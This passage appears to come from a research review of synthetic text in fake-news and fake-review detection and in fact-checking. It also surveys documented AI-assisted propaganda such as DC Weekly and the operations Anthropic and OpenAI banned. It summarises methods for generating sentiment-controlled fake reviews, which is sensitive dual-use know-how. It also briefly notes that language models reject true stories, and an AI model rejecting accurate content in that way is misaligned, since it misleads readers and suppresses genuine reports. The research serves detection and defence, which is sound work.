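Individuals have less chance to defend themselves. A disaster victim might use a language model to translate a message or correct its grammar, and a platform that rejected machine-written posts could suppress a genuine call for help. *CrisisFake* (2026), a dataset for studying social media posts about disasters, was built with this danger in mind. People writing in a second language have particular reason to use such tools, but Su and colleagues did not test their writing, so the effect on it could be larger or smaller than on paraphrased news. Light corrections probably leave fewer traces than a full paraphrase, but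 *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports that paraphrasing can make text look more machine-like to detectors.

A platform could try to correct for the shortcut by running a separate machine-text detector and treating the articles it flags more leniently. But this would give deceivers an incentive to use a language model, and it would work only as well as the machine-text detector. Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) found in *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* that both main types of detector are unreliable on new subjects, generators and styles.

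Wan and colleagues recommend using fake-news detectors only for an initial screening and leaving moderation decisions to experts. At the rates in the table, the experts would have to review 17 to 38 of every 100 true articles, so the platform would save much less work than the detector's accuracy suggests.

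## Synthetic reviews in the training of fake-review detectors

Fake-review detectors can easily learn the same shortcut, because researchers rarely have reliable human-written fakes to train them on. Many have therefore used a language model to write the fake reviews and taken the genuine ones from a website, so the reviews labeled "fake" are simply the machine-written ones.

Controllable generators are also better suited to faking reviews than news. People who fake reviews mainly want to raise or lower a rating, and generators such as DuNST control sentiment. A fake review needs only praise or a complaint and a few details that no reader can check, not the believable claim about public events that a fake news story needs.

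Reviews also give a detector less text to work with. Agrahari, Kumar and Singh (2025) point out in *Can You Really Trust That Review?* that reviews are shorter, more personal and more emotional than the essays, encyclopedia articles and news on which researchers have mostly tested machine-text detectors.

### What "fake" means in each dataset

When researchers pay people to write fake reviews, as Ott and colleagues did, they can be certain the reviews are fake. But unlike real paid reviewers, a crowd worker who invents a hotel stay for a study doesn't have to get past a filter. The economist Brett Hollenbeck says in Nautilus' *How can we spot fake product reviews?* that real paid reviewers write what looks like an authentic review because they have to get past filters. In his view, this is why many detectors that analyse text don't work well.

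Other datasets use a platform's decisions as labels. Yelp separates the reviews it recommends from those it filters out, and researchers treat the filtered ones as fake. One widely used Yelp collection has about 359,000 reviews, of which 10% are filtered. DianPing, a Chinese restaurant site, supplies similar labels. Because a filter can hide genuine reviews and miss convincing fakes, a detector trained on its decisions learns the same errors.

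The DeRev dataset has stronger evidence for its labels. Its fakes are Amazon book reviews by people who confessed to writing them for money, and there is also good evidence that its genuine reviews are genuine. But few people confess, so the fakes may come from a small and unusual group of writers.

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) documents sellers buying Amazon reviews in large private groups on Facebook and other sites. In this study, "fake" means paid for, which is close to what regulators care about, although a paid reviewer may have used the product and even liked it.

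These labels are not interchangeable. In one experiment, Liu and Poesio trained a RoBERTa detector on DeRev. It reached 95.8% accuracy on other DeRev reviews but only 48.2% on book reviews that Amazon had labelled, where guessing would give 50%. Both sets consist of Amazon book reviews, so the drop in accuracy must come mostly from differences in the writers, the books or what the label means.

### Reviews by GPT-2

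Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, showed that faking reviews already took little skill. They fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2 on millions of Amazon reviews and, separately, on 560,000 Yelp reviews. They generated 20 new reviews from a real one and used a BERT classifier to discard any whose sentiment didn't match the original. The classifier was about 96% accurate on real reviews.

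About 67% of the generated reviews had the intended sentiment before filtering, so a faker would have to discard about one in three. The researchers also tried controlling sentiment directly in an older kind of language model by fixing the value of a single "sentiment neuron", but this raised the share only to about 70%. Filtering was simpler and worked with any generator.

Eighty volunteers rated the reviews for fluency from 1 to 5. The fine-tuned GPT-2 scored 3.23 on Amazon-style reviews, compared with 2.95 for real ones, and 3.30 on Yelp-style reviews, compared with 3.49 for real ones. When the volunteers then had to pick the one real review out of four, they were right 25.9% of the time for Amazon and 28.3% for Yelp, compared with 25% for guessing. They saw only the first three sentences of each review, so they couldn't tell if a review later went off topic.

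Adelani and colleagues measured detectors by their equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fake reviews missed equals the share of genuine reviews flagged. Guessing gives 50%. The rate was 40.7% for Grover, 38.5% for GLTR and 23.5% for OpenAI's GPT-2 detector. Combining GLTR with the GPT-2 detector reduced it to 22.5%. If 8% of reviews were fake, as on Tripadvisor in 2024, only 23% of the reviews a detector with that error rate flagged would be fake.

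These detectors already existed, and Grover's had been trained on news. In 2022, Salminen and colleagues trained one specifically for reviews. They used GPT-2 to generate 20,000 reviews across ten Amazon product categories and fine-tuned RoBERTa to tell them from real ones. The detector was more accurate than human judges. According to *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace* (Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach, 2026), the team used machine-written reviews to get texts that were definitely fake, not to study machine writing.

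Using synthetic reviews solves only half of the labelling problem, because some of the Amazon reviews labelled genuine may be dishonest, as in Meng and colleagues' experiment. A detector that classifies those dishonest reviews as genuine is scored as correct.

### Keeping the first and last sentence

Liu and Poesio tested whether synthetic reviews help a detector find fakes that people wrote, which makes their study the most relevant one to the offset argument. Their generator keeps the first and last sentence of an existing review and writes a new middle:

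1. A language model reads the two sentences and proposes ten sentences to go between them. The researchers used OPT for English and GLM for Chinese, after fine-tuning both on reviews.
2. A second model, the coherence ranker, picks the proposal that fits best.
3. The program repeats this until the review has five sentences, three of them new.

In one example, the generator kept the opening of a review of a book about workers in Iraq and Afghanistan and added a middle section about "various perspectives" and dangerous working conditions. Plain GPT-2 did worse in early trials. Given a complaint about a bathroom product that kept falling off the wall, it generated praise for something bought for a son.

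In the most successful version, each synthetic review took the label, fake or genuine, of the review it was based on, so machine-written text appeared under both labels. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy.

| Test set | Original reviews in training | Synthetic reviews added | Accuracy without them | Accuracy with them | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeRev, books | 965 | 637 | 95.8% | 96.1% | 0.3 |
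| Amazon, books | 530 | 195 | 70.0% | 77.6% | 7.6 |
| Yelp, hotels and restaurants | not reported | not reported | 73.1% | 79.2% | 6.1 |
| DianPing, restaurants | 2,152 | 2,657 | 73.1% | 78.4% | 5.2 |

The paper's abstract gives the gains as 0.3, 10.9, 8.3 and 7.2 percentage points, but these are relative increases. On Amazon, for example, the gain was 7.65 points, which is 10.9% of the original 70%.

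The Yelp and DianPing results are also weaker than they look. The published precision and recall imply that about a third of the test reviews were fake, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been roughly 67% accurate. With synthetic data added to its training, RoBERTa still caught only about 51% of the filtered reviews on each site, up from 46% on Yelp and 43% on DianPing.

The labels on the synthetic reviews mattered more than their number. When the researchers labelled every synthetic review as fake, the share of filtered reviews that RoBERTa caught fell to about 5% on both sites, even though the DianPing training set now had six times as many fake reviews as genuine ones. The detector had probably learned the authorship shortcut, as Su and colleagues' detectors did with news. On Amazon, the same labelling made little difference to RoBERTa, but the share of fakes that a simpler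 classifier caught fell from 64% to 9%.

### Why DeRev showed almost no gain

The gain on DeRev, the set with the most trustworthy labels, is one more correctly classified review out of 311 in the test set. It disappeared when the researchers balanced the training set, and adding the same synthetic reviews lowered the simpler classifier's score by 3.5 points. The paper reports an F1 of 96.2 on DeRev, above the previous best of 92.9, but RoBERTa had already reached 95.7 without synthetic text.

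One reason is that the original detector made only 13 mistakes, which left little room for improvement. Another is that the researchers made the synthetic reviews for this test from Amazon's labelled reviews, not from DeRev. Adding the Amazon reviews themselves lowered accuracy to 94.2%, so text derived from them was unlikely to help much. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether synthetic versions of confessed fakes would be useful. To find out, researchers could train on perhaps 50 DeRev reviews, add synthetic versions of those 50, and test on the rest.

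Test reviews may have leaked into the detector's training data, which could also explain the contrast with the other three sets. The researchers fine-tuned their generator on all the available reviews, including those they later used for testing. They don't say whether they excluded the test reviews when choosing first and last sentences. If they didn't, the detector could have trained on sentences copied from the test reviews, with the correct label attached.

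Some of the synthetic training reviews may have been generated from test reviews. The Amazon set has 700 reviews, 530 for training and 170 for testing, and the researchers made 637 synthetic reviews from it. Unless they used some reviews more than once, at least 107 of the synthetic reviews must have come from test reviews. A detector trained on DeRev and the 637 synthetic reviews reached 82.9% on the Amazon test, while one trained on DeRev and the 530 original training reviews reached only 58.2%. Synthetic reviews should not normally improve a detector so much more than the originals do. For DianPing, too, the synthetic reviews outnumbered the original training reviews by about 500.

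DeRev is the one test where this kind of leak could not have happened, because its synthetic reviews came from elsewhere. That doesn't prove that a leak caused the other gains, but until someone repeats the experiment with the test reviews kept strictly separate, the gain of 5 to 8 points is best read as an upper limit.

### Reviews by newer models

Detectors trained on reviews by newer models recognise other reviews of the same kind very accurately. Schäfer and colleagues collected about 79,000 reviews by six models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-R1. They started from one- or two-sentence summaries of real Google reviews written before 2018, and varied the rating, the instructions and the tone, using 117 different tones. For some reviews, they told the model to add spelling mistakes and sound more human. A RoBERTa detector still reached an F1 of 99.98% on held-out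 reviews, whereas the readers in Meng and colleagues' experiment were right 50.8% of the time.

The detector did worse on RAID, a collection that includes Reddit posts, news and film reviews. The Google-style reviews were also 100 to 300 words long, which gives a detector far more text to analyze than the two-line reviews common on shopping sites.

Agrahari and colleagues tried to broaden training data with reviews by seven models in five areas, from clothing to films. Their comparison of human and machine writing shows that any single cue would be unreliable. People's reviews had a more varied vocabulary than those of all seven models on one measure, but four of the models scored higher than people on another.

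A collection of synthetic reviews cannot cover models that don't exist yet, as *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) points out. The paper tests its detector on text from Gemini 2.0 Pro, a model whose output was not in its training data.

Liu and Poesio (2025), in *Exploring the Usage of Knowledge Graphs*, tried to make synthetic reviews more realistic by giving Llama 3.1 facts about books. The detector's task here was to identify machine-written reviews, so fake reviews from DeRev whose human writers had confessed counted as "human". Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 88.8% when the researchers put the facts in the prompt, a difference that was not statistically significant, and to 89.8% when they built the facts into the model's input layer. They present this as a benefit of better training data, but they also write that they used the new reviews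 only for testing. If so, the higher accuracy would mean that the supposedly more realistic reviews were slightly easier to detect.

### Accounts, timing and shared reviewers

In *Detecting LLM-Generated Spam Reviews by Integrating Language Model Embeddings*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe FraudSquad, a detector that combines a review's text with information about who posted it, when, and for which product. FraudSquad links reviews by the same user, and reviews of the same product that have the same star rating or were posted in the same month. Each review's score then depends partly on the reviews linked to it.

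The researchers had three models write five positive reviews for each of 500 poorly rated Amazon products. They then simulated a campaign in which hijacked accounts each posted two of these reviews within five days of a product's first real review. The FraudSquad detector trained on about 900 labelled reviews, of which only about 25 were spam, and reached an AUC above 99.9% for all three models.

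The detector's AUC was 70.3% on human-written Yelp reviews, where it had to identify the ones Yelp had filtered. It caught 38% of the filtered reviews, and only a third of the reviews it flagged had been filtered. Its AUC was 99.4% on posts from large paid campaigns on a Chinese question-and-answer site, where the spammers behaved in more obvious patterns. Using the links between reviews improved detection most on these two human-written datasets.

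Liu and colleagues say that a machine-written review is not necessarily spam, and define spam as coordinated posting from controlled accounts. Their simulated data cannot test this distinction because every review they generated with a model was spam. They also set a fixed schedule for the simulated campaign, which real fraudsters would not follow.

JD.com, a large Chinese retailer, compared several methods on 300,000 of its own reviews. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JARVIS*, report these F1 scores, multiplied by 100:

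| Method | What it mainly uses | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FraudSquad | Text and links between reviews | 64.1 |
| A detector for machine-written restaurant reviews | Text | 75.9 |
| A method for finding products that buy reviews | Networks of reviewers | 80.9 |
| JD.com's existing system | Text and risk signals | 88.7 |
| JARVIS | Similar reviews, accounts, devices and IP addresses | 94.2 |

JARVIS finds the 25 recent reviews most similar to a suspicious one, then looks up which accounts, devices and internet addresses they share. A language model reads this evidence and gives a verdict with reasons. Removing the account, device and address data hurt performance more than removing the similar reviews. In live use, JARVIS caught 27% more deceptive reviews and cut manual checking time by 75%.

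The system needed no training on synthetic reviews or on any labelled reviews. However, the comparison comes from the company that built it, and the paper doesn't explain how JD.com decided which reviews were deceptive. The paper also doesn't list FraudSquad among the methods that the team retrained on JD.com's data, and a lack of retraining may partly explain FraudSquad's low score.

Outsiders cannot see reviewers' devices or internet addresses, but they can see which products each reviewer has reviewed. He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, look for products that share unusually many reviewers, which happens when sellers recruit from the same pool. A seller can easily improve the wording of a fake review but has much less control over which other products the reviewer has been paid to praise. In Amazon's home and kitchen category,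 with 65,000 products and 11 million reviews, the method flagged about 1,500 products whose sellers had likely bought fake reviews, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

*TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) combines review text with networks and the intervals between posts to detect fake profiles run by language models. On one type of attack, its F1 was 10.9 points higher than that of the best text-only detector.

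A purchase record does not prove that a review is genuine. In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor and Tosyali describe campaigns that use social media to recruit real customers, who buy the product and whose reviews can therefore carry a verified-purchase mark. Their detection method, which uses only public data, found 92.2% of the recruited reviewers they had identified separately. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products that had appeared in Facebook recruitment groups. A detector trained to recognise machine-written text would miss these reviews if the recruits wrote them themselves.

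## Synthetic text for training fact-checking models and testing current language models

A fact-checking model takes a claim and a piece of evidence, such as an encyclopedia passage, and predicts whether the evidence supports the claim. It is of little use for checking reviews, because no document records details such as whether a guest's bed was soft. It is more promising for news, which mostly covers public events that other people have also written about.

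A style-based detector uses only the article itself, checking for wording that is typical of fakes. A fact-checking model compares a claim with evidence, so it can reject even a professionally written falsehood. But it will accept a false claim if the evidence contains the same error, and it can't confirm a true one that the evidence doesn't mention.

### Making a claim and its label together

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-shot Fact Verification by Claim Generation*, produced training examples from Wikipedia without asking anyone to label them. One of their passages mentions that Forbes ranked Budapest as Europe's seventh most idyllic place to live. The method turns it into two claims:

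1. A program picks a specific detail from the passage, here "7th".
2. The language model BART writes a question to which "7th" is the answer.
3. A second copy of BART combines the question and answer into a statement that Budapest ranks 7th among idyllic places to live in Europe. The passage supports this claim.
4. The program swaps "7th" for a similar detail, "11th", and repeats step 3. The passage refutes the new claim.

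Claims with the third label, "not enough information", come from questions about other sentences in the same Wikipedia article. One such claim, that Budapest is the capital of Hungary, is true but doesn't follow from the passage.

The program labels each claim according to how it generated the claim, so nobody has to check whether the claim is true. The label "refuted" is wrong when the replacement is also correct. For example, if the program replaces James Cameron with Jon Landau as the producer of *Avatar*, the "refuted" claim is true, because both men produced the film. Pan and colleagues found two such cases in a sample of 100 claims.

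This design also avoids the authorship shortcut, because a machine wrote the claims under all three labels.

The researchers trained RoBERTa on 100,000 synthetic claims of each kind and tested it on FEVER, a large collection of human-written claims based on Wikipedia. The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100.

| Test | Guessing | Trained on synthetic claims | Trained on human-written claims |
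|---|---|---|---|
| Supported or refuted | 50.0 | 78.1 | 95.1 |
| Supported or refuted, with clues in the wording removed | 50.0 | 77.1 | 85.5 |
| All three labels | 33.3 | 62.6 | 87.8 |

Training on synthetic claims worked far better than no training but clearly worse than training on human-written claims. With three labels, the gap between synthetic and human-written claims is 25.2 points, although the paper reports 15.2. The gap narrowed from 17.0 points to 8.4 on the test without clues in the wording, because the model trained on human-written claims had partly relied on those clues.

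Synthetic claims helped most when human labels were scarce. With only 50 human-labelled claims of each kind, RoBERTa scored 78.6 after first training on the synthetic claims and 52.9 without that step. In contrast, synthetic text improved whole-article detectors most clearly when developers already had a sizeable collection of human-made fakes.

The synthetic claims were too simple, however, because they rarely required common sense or outside knowledge. Pan and colleagues examined 200 claims from FEVER and found that 38% of the supported ones and 16% of the refuted ones did. For example, one claim is that Slovenia uses the euro, and its passage reports that Slovenia joined the European Union in 2004.

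### Claims that combine several facts

Later researchers built harder examples. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes two methods, one of which starts from a claim. For each fact in the claim, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only together, and then it writes a document that contains all the sentences. Leaving out one sentence produces a nearly identical document that no longer supports the claim. The same claim therefore appears as both supported and unsupported, and the model has to use the evidence to tell the two cases apart.

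The other method starts from a real document. GPT-4 summarises part of it in one sentence. The program then deletes one sentence of the document at a time, and GPT-4 judges whether the remaining text still supports the summary. These judgments are used as labels, so some labels may be wrong.

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *FactCG* that 71% of the claims from this second method depended on a single link between two things in the document, compared with 43% to 51% of claims that language models had written in answers and summaries. In their method, GPT-4o maps a document as a network of people, places and things, then writes a claim that follows a chain of three or four links, such as "the mayor's brother runs the company that built the bridge". GPT-4o then removes one link from the document, such as the brother's job, so that the document no longer supports the claim. The claim can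 then be labelled as unsupported without relying on GPT-4o to judge it, provided that GPT-4o has removed the link completely.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, generated similar claims by linking facts from several Wikipedia articles. The table shows how adding synthetic examples to other training data changed models' results. The first two results are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected. Guessing gives 50%. The last result is macro-F1.

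| Model before the addition | Synthetic examples added | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, an earlier checker trained on 4.7 million examples | 14,000 from *MiniCheck* | 70.4 | 72.7 |
| DeBERTa, trained on *MiniCheck*'s data | 16,700 from Lei and colleagues | 74.1 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 57,000 human-written examples | 25,200 from Seo and colleagues | 81.1 | 83.8 |

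The gains are only two to three points, but they appear with different models and methods. In Seo and colleagues' experiment, the improvement came mainly from tests that require complex reasoning. The score rose from 58.5 to 66.0 on one of these tests and from 75.6 to 81.0 on another. On the collection that *MiniCheck* introduced, it rose only from 80.8 to 81.1.

The suitability of the examples also mattered more than their number. A Flan-T5 model trained on 163,000 human-written examples scored 61.4 on that collection. The same model trained on 21,000 of the hardest human-written examples and *MiniCheck*'s 14,000 synthetic ones scored 74.7. People had written the 163,000 examples for a different task, with less complex claims, so this result doesn't mean that machine-written examples are better than human ones in general.

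The collection, LLM-AggreFact, mostly contains sentences that language models wrote when summarising documents or answering questions. Only one of its original ten datasets has human-written claims, and those come from Wikipedia. The results therefore show that synthetic data helps to catch a language model's mistakes, but they are weaker evidence about false claims that people write to deceive.

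Even the improved checkers often match words instead of reasoning. Lei and colleagues took claims that needed several sentences of evidence and deleted one of those sentences. Their best model still accepted 55% of the claims it had accepted with the full evidence, compared with 62% for a *MiniCheck* model of the same design. A larger MiniCheck model made the opposite error, rejecting the claim that water boils at 100°C when the document gave the boiling point as 212°F (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026, *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*).

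They also found that checking most claims in LLM-AggreFact requires little more than finding the matching passage, so high scores on it are weak evidence that a model can check harder claims. They used GPT-4o-mini's explanations to see what reasoning each claim needed, and discarded the 21% of examples on which its verdict differed from the official label. The discarded claims were probably harder than average, so the finding may be somewhat exaggerated.

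### Small checkers against large models

The main reason to train a small fact-checking model has been cost. *MiniCheck*'s best model scored 74.7 on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, close to GPT-4's 75.3. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4.

Lei and colleagues' model scored 77.2, compared with 75.9 for GPT-4o, although they had used GPT-4o to help write the model's training examples. But they adjusted their model's threshold separately for each of 11 datasets, and probably didn't do this for GPT-4o.

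In *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026), a model with a billion parameters scored 78.1 on LLM-AggreFact. The synthetic text was the explanations, which GPT-4o-mini wrote for 24,100 examples with existing labels. The small model learned to write an explanation before its verdict. The researchers report that the score fell to 57.5 without the explanations. But the version without them scored only 21.7 on scientific claims, far below guessing, which suggests that its training or output had gone wrong in some other way. The model with explanations also had an advantage over the general models it beat, because it was trained on LLM-AggreFact's own development examples. On claims that required arithmetic, it scored 52.2%, barely better than guessing.

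Large models do better when given a few worked examples. Seo and colleagues tested this on about 1,600 claims from 14 collections. OpenAI's o1 scored 88.7 with nine examples in its instructions and 85.4 without them. A MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters scored 81.2.

The researchers had first corrected or removed about 16% of the original claims because the labels were wrong or debatable. This moved MiniCheck from second place to fifth among nine models. The corrections may slightly favour large models, because the researchers looked for errors only where at least one of four large models disagreed with the label, though they left those four out of the ranking.

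Small models are still much cheaper. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a recent comparison in which one checker scored about 2.9 points below a leading general model but cost about 1/64 as much.

### When the evidence is missing

All these tests give models the evidence, which is often the hardest part to obtain. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*, Devasier, Putta and colleagues (2026) generated 78,503 claims from 434 tables of economic and social statistics, averaging more than 500,000 rows each. The models' main difficulty was finding the right figures.

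The evidence needed to check a new rumour may not exist yet. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) argues that models of this kind cannot refute most false claims the way professional fact-checkers do. A reporter can phone the hospital named in a rumour, but a model can only compare the rumour with existing text. Many checkers, including *MiniCheck*'s, also use only two labels, "supported" and "unsupported", so a true report of something that happened an hour ago would get the same verdict as a made-up one.

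The 2022 paper also found that models trained on a large fact-checking dataset relied on leaked evidence, text from articles in which fact-checkers had already debunked the claim. Such a model may fail on new rumours even if it does well on old ones. The same problem limits the findings of *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), which tested 15 language models on claims that PolitiFact had judged and concludes that they need carefully chosen context even when they can reason and search the web. The context consisted of summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, so it would help only with claims that had already been checked.

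*ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) combined a small, 4-billion-parameter model with live web search. It reached 76.4% accuracy on AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims from fact-checking organisations, beating earlier systems built on GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on examples of the whole process of searching and checking. Claude Opus 4.8, a general model from Anthropic, received claims with known labels and wrote 1,447 demonstrations of how to group the claims, search for evidence and reach the right verdict. Training on these raised Qwen3-8B's macro-F1 from 49.5 to 73.4 on one test and from 54.3 to 74.1 on another, whose claims came from a different source. Opus scored 65.1 and 72.2, but without access to search, so the comparison doesn't show which model is the better checker.

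The untrained Qwen model accepted about 89% of the unsupported claims in the first test. Training cut this to 42%, a big improvement but still far too high for a platform to rely on the model. These claims again came from answers written by language models.

Small open models still have difficulty checking real claims, even with the right evidence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave four models 300 claims from AVeriTeC, each with the fact-checkers' evidence mixed with irrelevant passages. The models chose between four verdicts, including "conflicting evidence". A 9-billion-parameter model was right on 186 claims (62%). A 27-billion-parameter model from the same family was right on only 156, mainly because it declined to decide more often. Asking the smaller model five times and taking the majority verdict raised its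 total to 196.

When the researchers withheld the relevant evidence, the systems they tested still gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been correct, because a model can memorize well-known claims during training.

### Synthetic fake news as a test

Synthetic fakes can also test models that have had no special training. In *Many Ways to Be Fake*, Wang and colleagues started with 4,000 claims, half of which the fact-checking site Snopes had judged true and half false. They used language models to turn claims and topics into MANYFAKE, a collection of 6,798 fake stories. Their six strategies for doing this were based on what the paid creators in their earlier competition had done.

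The table shows the share of stories that three models labelled as fake. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash used their medium reasoning settings. Ranges cover two versions of the collection, whose stories were revised in different ways.

| How the story was made | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding a false statement | 29% | 88–89% | 95% |
| Inventing a story on a given topic | 10–12% | 64–67% | 90–92% |
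| Imitating an existing article | 12–13% | 60–64% | 75–77% |
| Inventing a context for a true claim | 1–2% | 46–56% | 70–78% |
| Pairing a true claim with a false context | 2% | 43–47% | 63–66% |
| Slightly misstating a fact | 1–2% | 46–52% | 61–66% |

Gemini 3 Flash came out about 18 months after GPT-4o, so progress has been fast. Google and OpenAI have since released new models, so the best models would probably score higher now.

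A likely reason for the gap between invented stories and slightly distorted ones is that a reader with good general knowledge may recognise that an event never happened, but needs a source to notice that a report has changed a figure. The models in this test received only the article, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training and on inconsistencies in the text.

In Wang and colleagues' table of results, reasoning improved Gemini, raising its score on slightly misstated facts by 11 to 12 points. With reasoning, GPT-5.1 improved on three strategies and got worse on the other three, although the researchers write that reasoning improved both of the newer models.

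MANYFAKE contains only fakes, so its scores don't measure how often a model labels true stories fake. Some of the improvement since GPT-4o could therefore come from newer models being more likely to label any story fake. This is a realistic concern, since *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* discusses language models that reject true stories.

As with machine-text detectors, whether a platform could use such a model would depend largely on how often it flagged accurate articles. If 5% of articles contained a small distortion and the model caught 63% of them, 77% of its flags would be correct at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only 25% at a rate of 10%.

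The labels are less of a problem. Two researchers reviewed a sample of 480 stories and used the results to remove unsuitable ones from the whole collection. They could not confirm whether about 4% of the stories left in the sample were true or false, too few to explain why Gemini missed more than a third of the slight distortions. However, the stories were based on claims that Snopes had already published, and the models may have seen some of these claims in training, so distortions of today's news could be harder to catch.

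### Whether special detectors are still worth training

General models are also getting better at following the news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on questions about emerging news over 14 days. They answered 88.1% correctly on average, and the top four each exceeded 90%. Gemini 3 Flash made about one mistake in every 22 questions. Answering questions about the news is easier than noticing an error unprompted, but both require the same knowledge.

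A platform that wants to check a few hundred important stories a day would probably do better to give a leading general model access to search and have people review the results than to train its own detector. Specially trained checkers make more sense for millions of posts, where price matters, or for private documents that a company does not want to send to an outside provider. They can also suit a narrow subject. *FISCAL* (2025) reports that training a MiniCheck model on synthetic financial claims raised its F1 on a set of financial claims from 53.1 to 60.7.

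A platform could also use a small model to check everything and a large one to check the doubtful cases. *GauntletScore* cites a test of this arrangement on 495 claims, in which it changed the cost more than the accuracy.

This evidence supports using synthetic text in fact-checking, but gives little support for releasing new controllable generators. Most of the recent training examples were generated by GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama and Claude, which already existed for other purposes. Generators like DuNST also offer a different kind of control. They can make a text positive or keep it on the subject of business, but neither property determines whether a passage supports a claim. Feng and colleagues' suggestion that DuNST's texts might improve fact-checking models therefore remains untested.

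The methods also carry less risk than a generator of complete fake articles, because most of their output is single sentences with a detail changed. Even so, Pan and colleagues released their code but not the false claims, which they feared might end up on public websites and mislead people or other models. Huang and McKeown made the opposite choice with PropaNews.

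## Observed use in propaganda and in online reviews

People who deceive readers hide how they work, so observing real use is harder than running an experiment. A fair amount of evidence about propaganda is now public, much of it from AI companies that searched their own records, but much less is public about reviews.

### A propaganda site before and after it adopted a language model

The most careful measurement is of DC Weekly, the fake American news site whose articles Wack and colleagues tested on readers. The researchers downloaded a nearly complete record of the site's posts before the BBC exposed it in December 2023. They analysed 22,889 articles from April to November of that year and concluded that the operators switched from copying stories to rewriting them on 20 September. From that day the wording no longer matched anything online, though the facts, quotations and pictures often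 still matched another outlet's story. One article also contained a statement that GPT-3 had generated it.

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. The operators had slowed down in the two months beforehand, so Wack and colleagues used the busier months before that as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. They acknowledge that something else inside the operation could have changed at the same time. The published totals imply that the operators were already posting roughly 65 to 80 articles a day in those busier months just by copying.

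The articles' subjects changed too. A text classifier scored articles from June and October 2023 from 0 to 1 on how clearly they concerned a topic. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, while it fell from 0.57 to 0.39 for US domestic news. The Israel-Hamas war began that October, but the scores for guns and crime still rose substantially after the researchers accounted for articles about Israel and Ukraine.

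They also report that topics became more diverse, based on a rise in average entropy from 0.29 to 0.45. This is weaker evidence than it seems because they calculated entropy for each article and then averaged the results, which measures how many topics a typical article mixes together. A site could cover far more subjects without changing that average if each article kept to one.

The sources of the stories are better evidence of a wider range. When the operators could only copy, they relied on a few partisan sites that already had the slant they wanted. With a model, they could take a story from a mainstream outlet, or translate one from Russian state media, and add the slant themselves. Some articles still contained notes from the model about its instructions. One note described the tone as critical of American support for the war in Ukraine and cynical about NATO. Other notes showed that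 the model had scored candidate stories for importance, presumably to help the operators choose. So control over tone was useful here, even though the rewritten articles were no more persuasive than the copied ones.

Most of this output was probably background. It made DC Weekly look like a working newspaper, which helped when the operators published an invented story. The best known was that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated it. Wack and colleagues do not attribute the invented stories to the model, so the increase in output does not mean that more lies succeeded.

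### Operations that AI companies caught

Companies that run language models publish threat reports about accounts they have banned. They often rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (content confined to one community on one platform) to 6.

Text published in large volumes often attracts very few readers. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes about 70 fake news sites that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The operators registered the sites within ten weeks in mid-2025 and used Anthropic's model Claude to help fill them with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Their software rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. About 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 fake commenters promoted the articles, but most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement.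 Two years earlier, a few dozen such sites were enough to make the news. *Machine-Made Media* (2023) cites a Bloomberg report from May 2023 that people had used chatbots to create "dozens" of news content farms.

Two Chinese campaigns were even less successful. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes posts that blamed data centres for high electricity bills and attacked American tariffs. Most received little or no response.

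Operations reached more people when an established outlet carried their material. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcast the operation's content every day. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, whose articles appeared on African news websites. Many carried the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen but does not seem to exist. OpenAI's researchers found his name on 53 articles online. By contrast, one of the operation's Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none.

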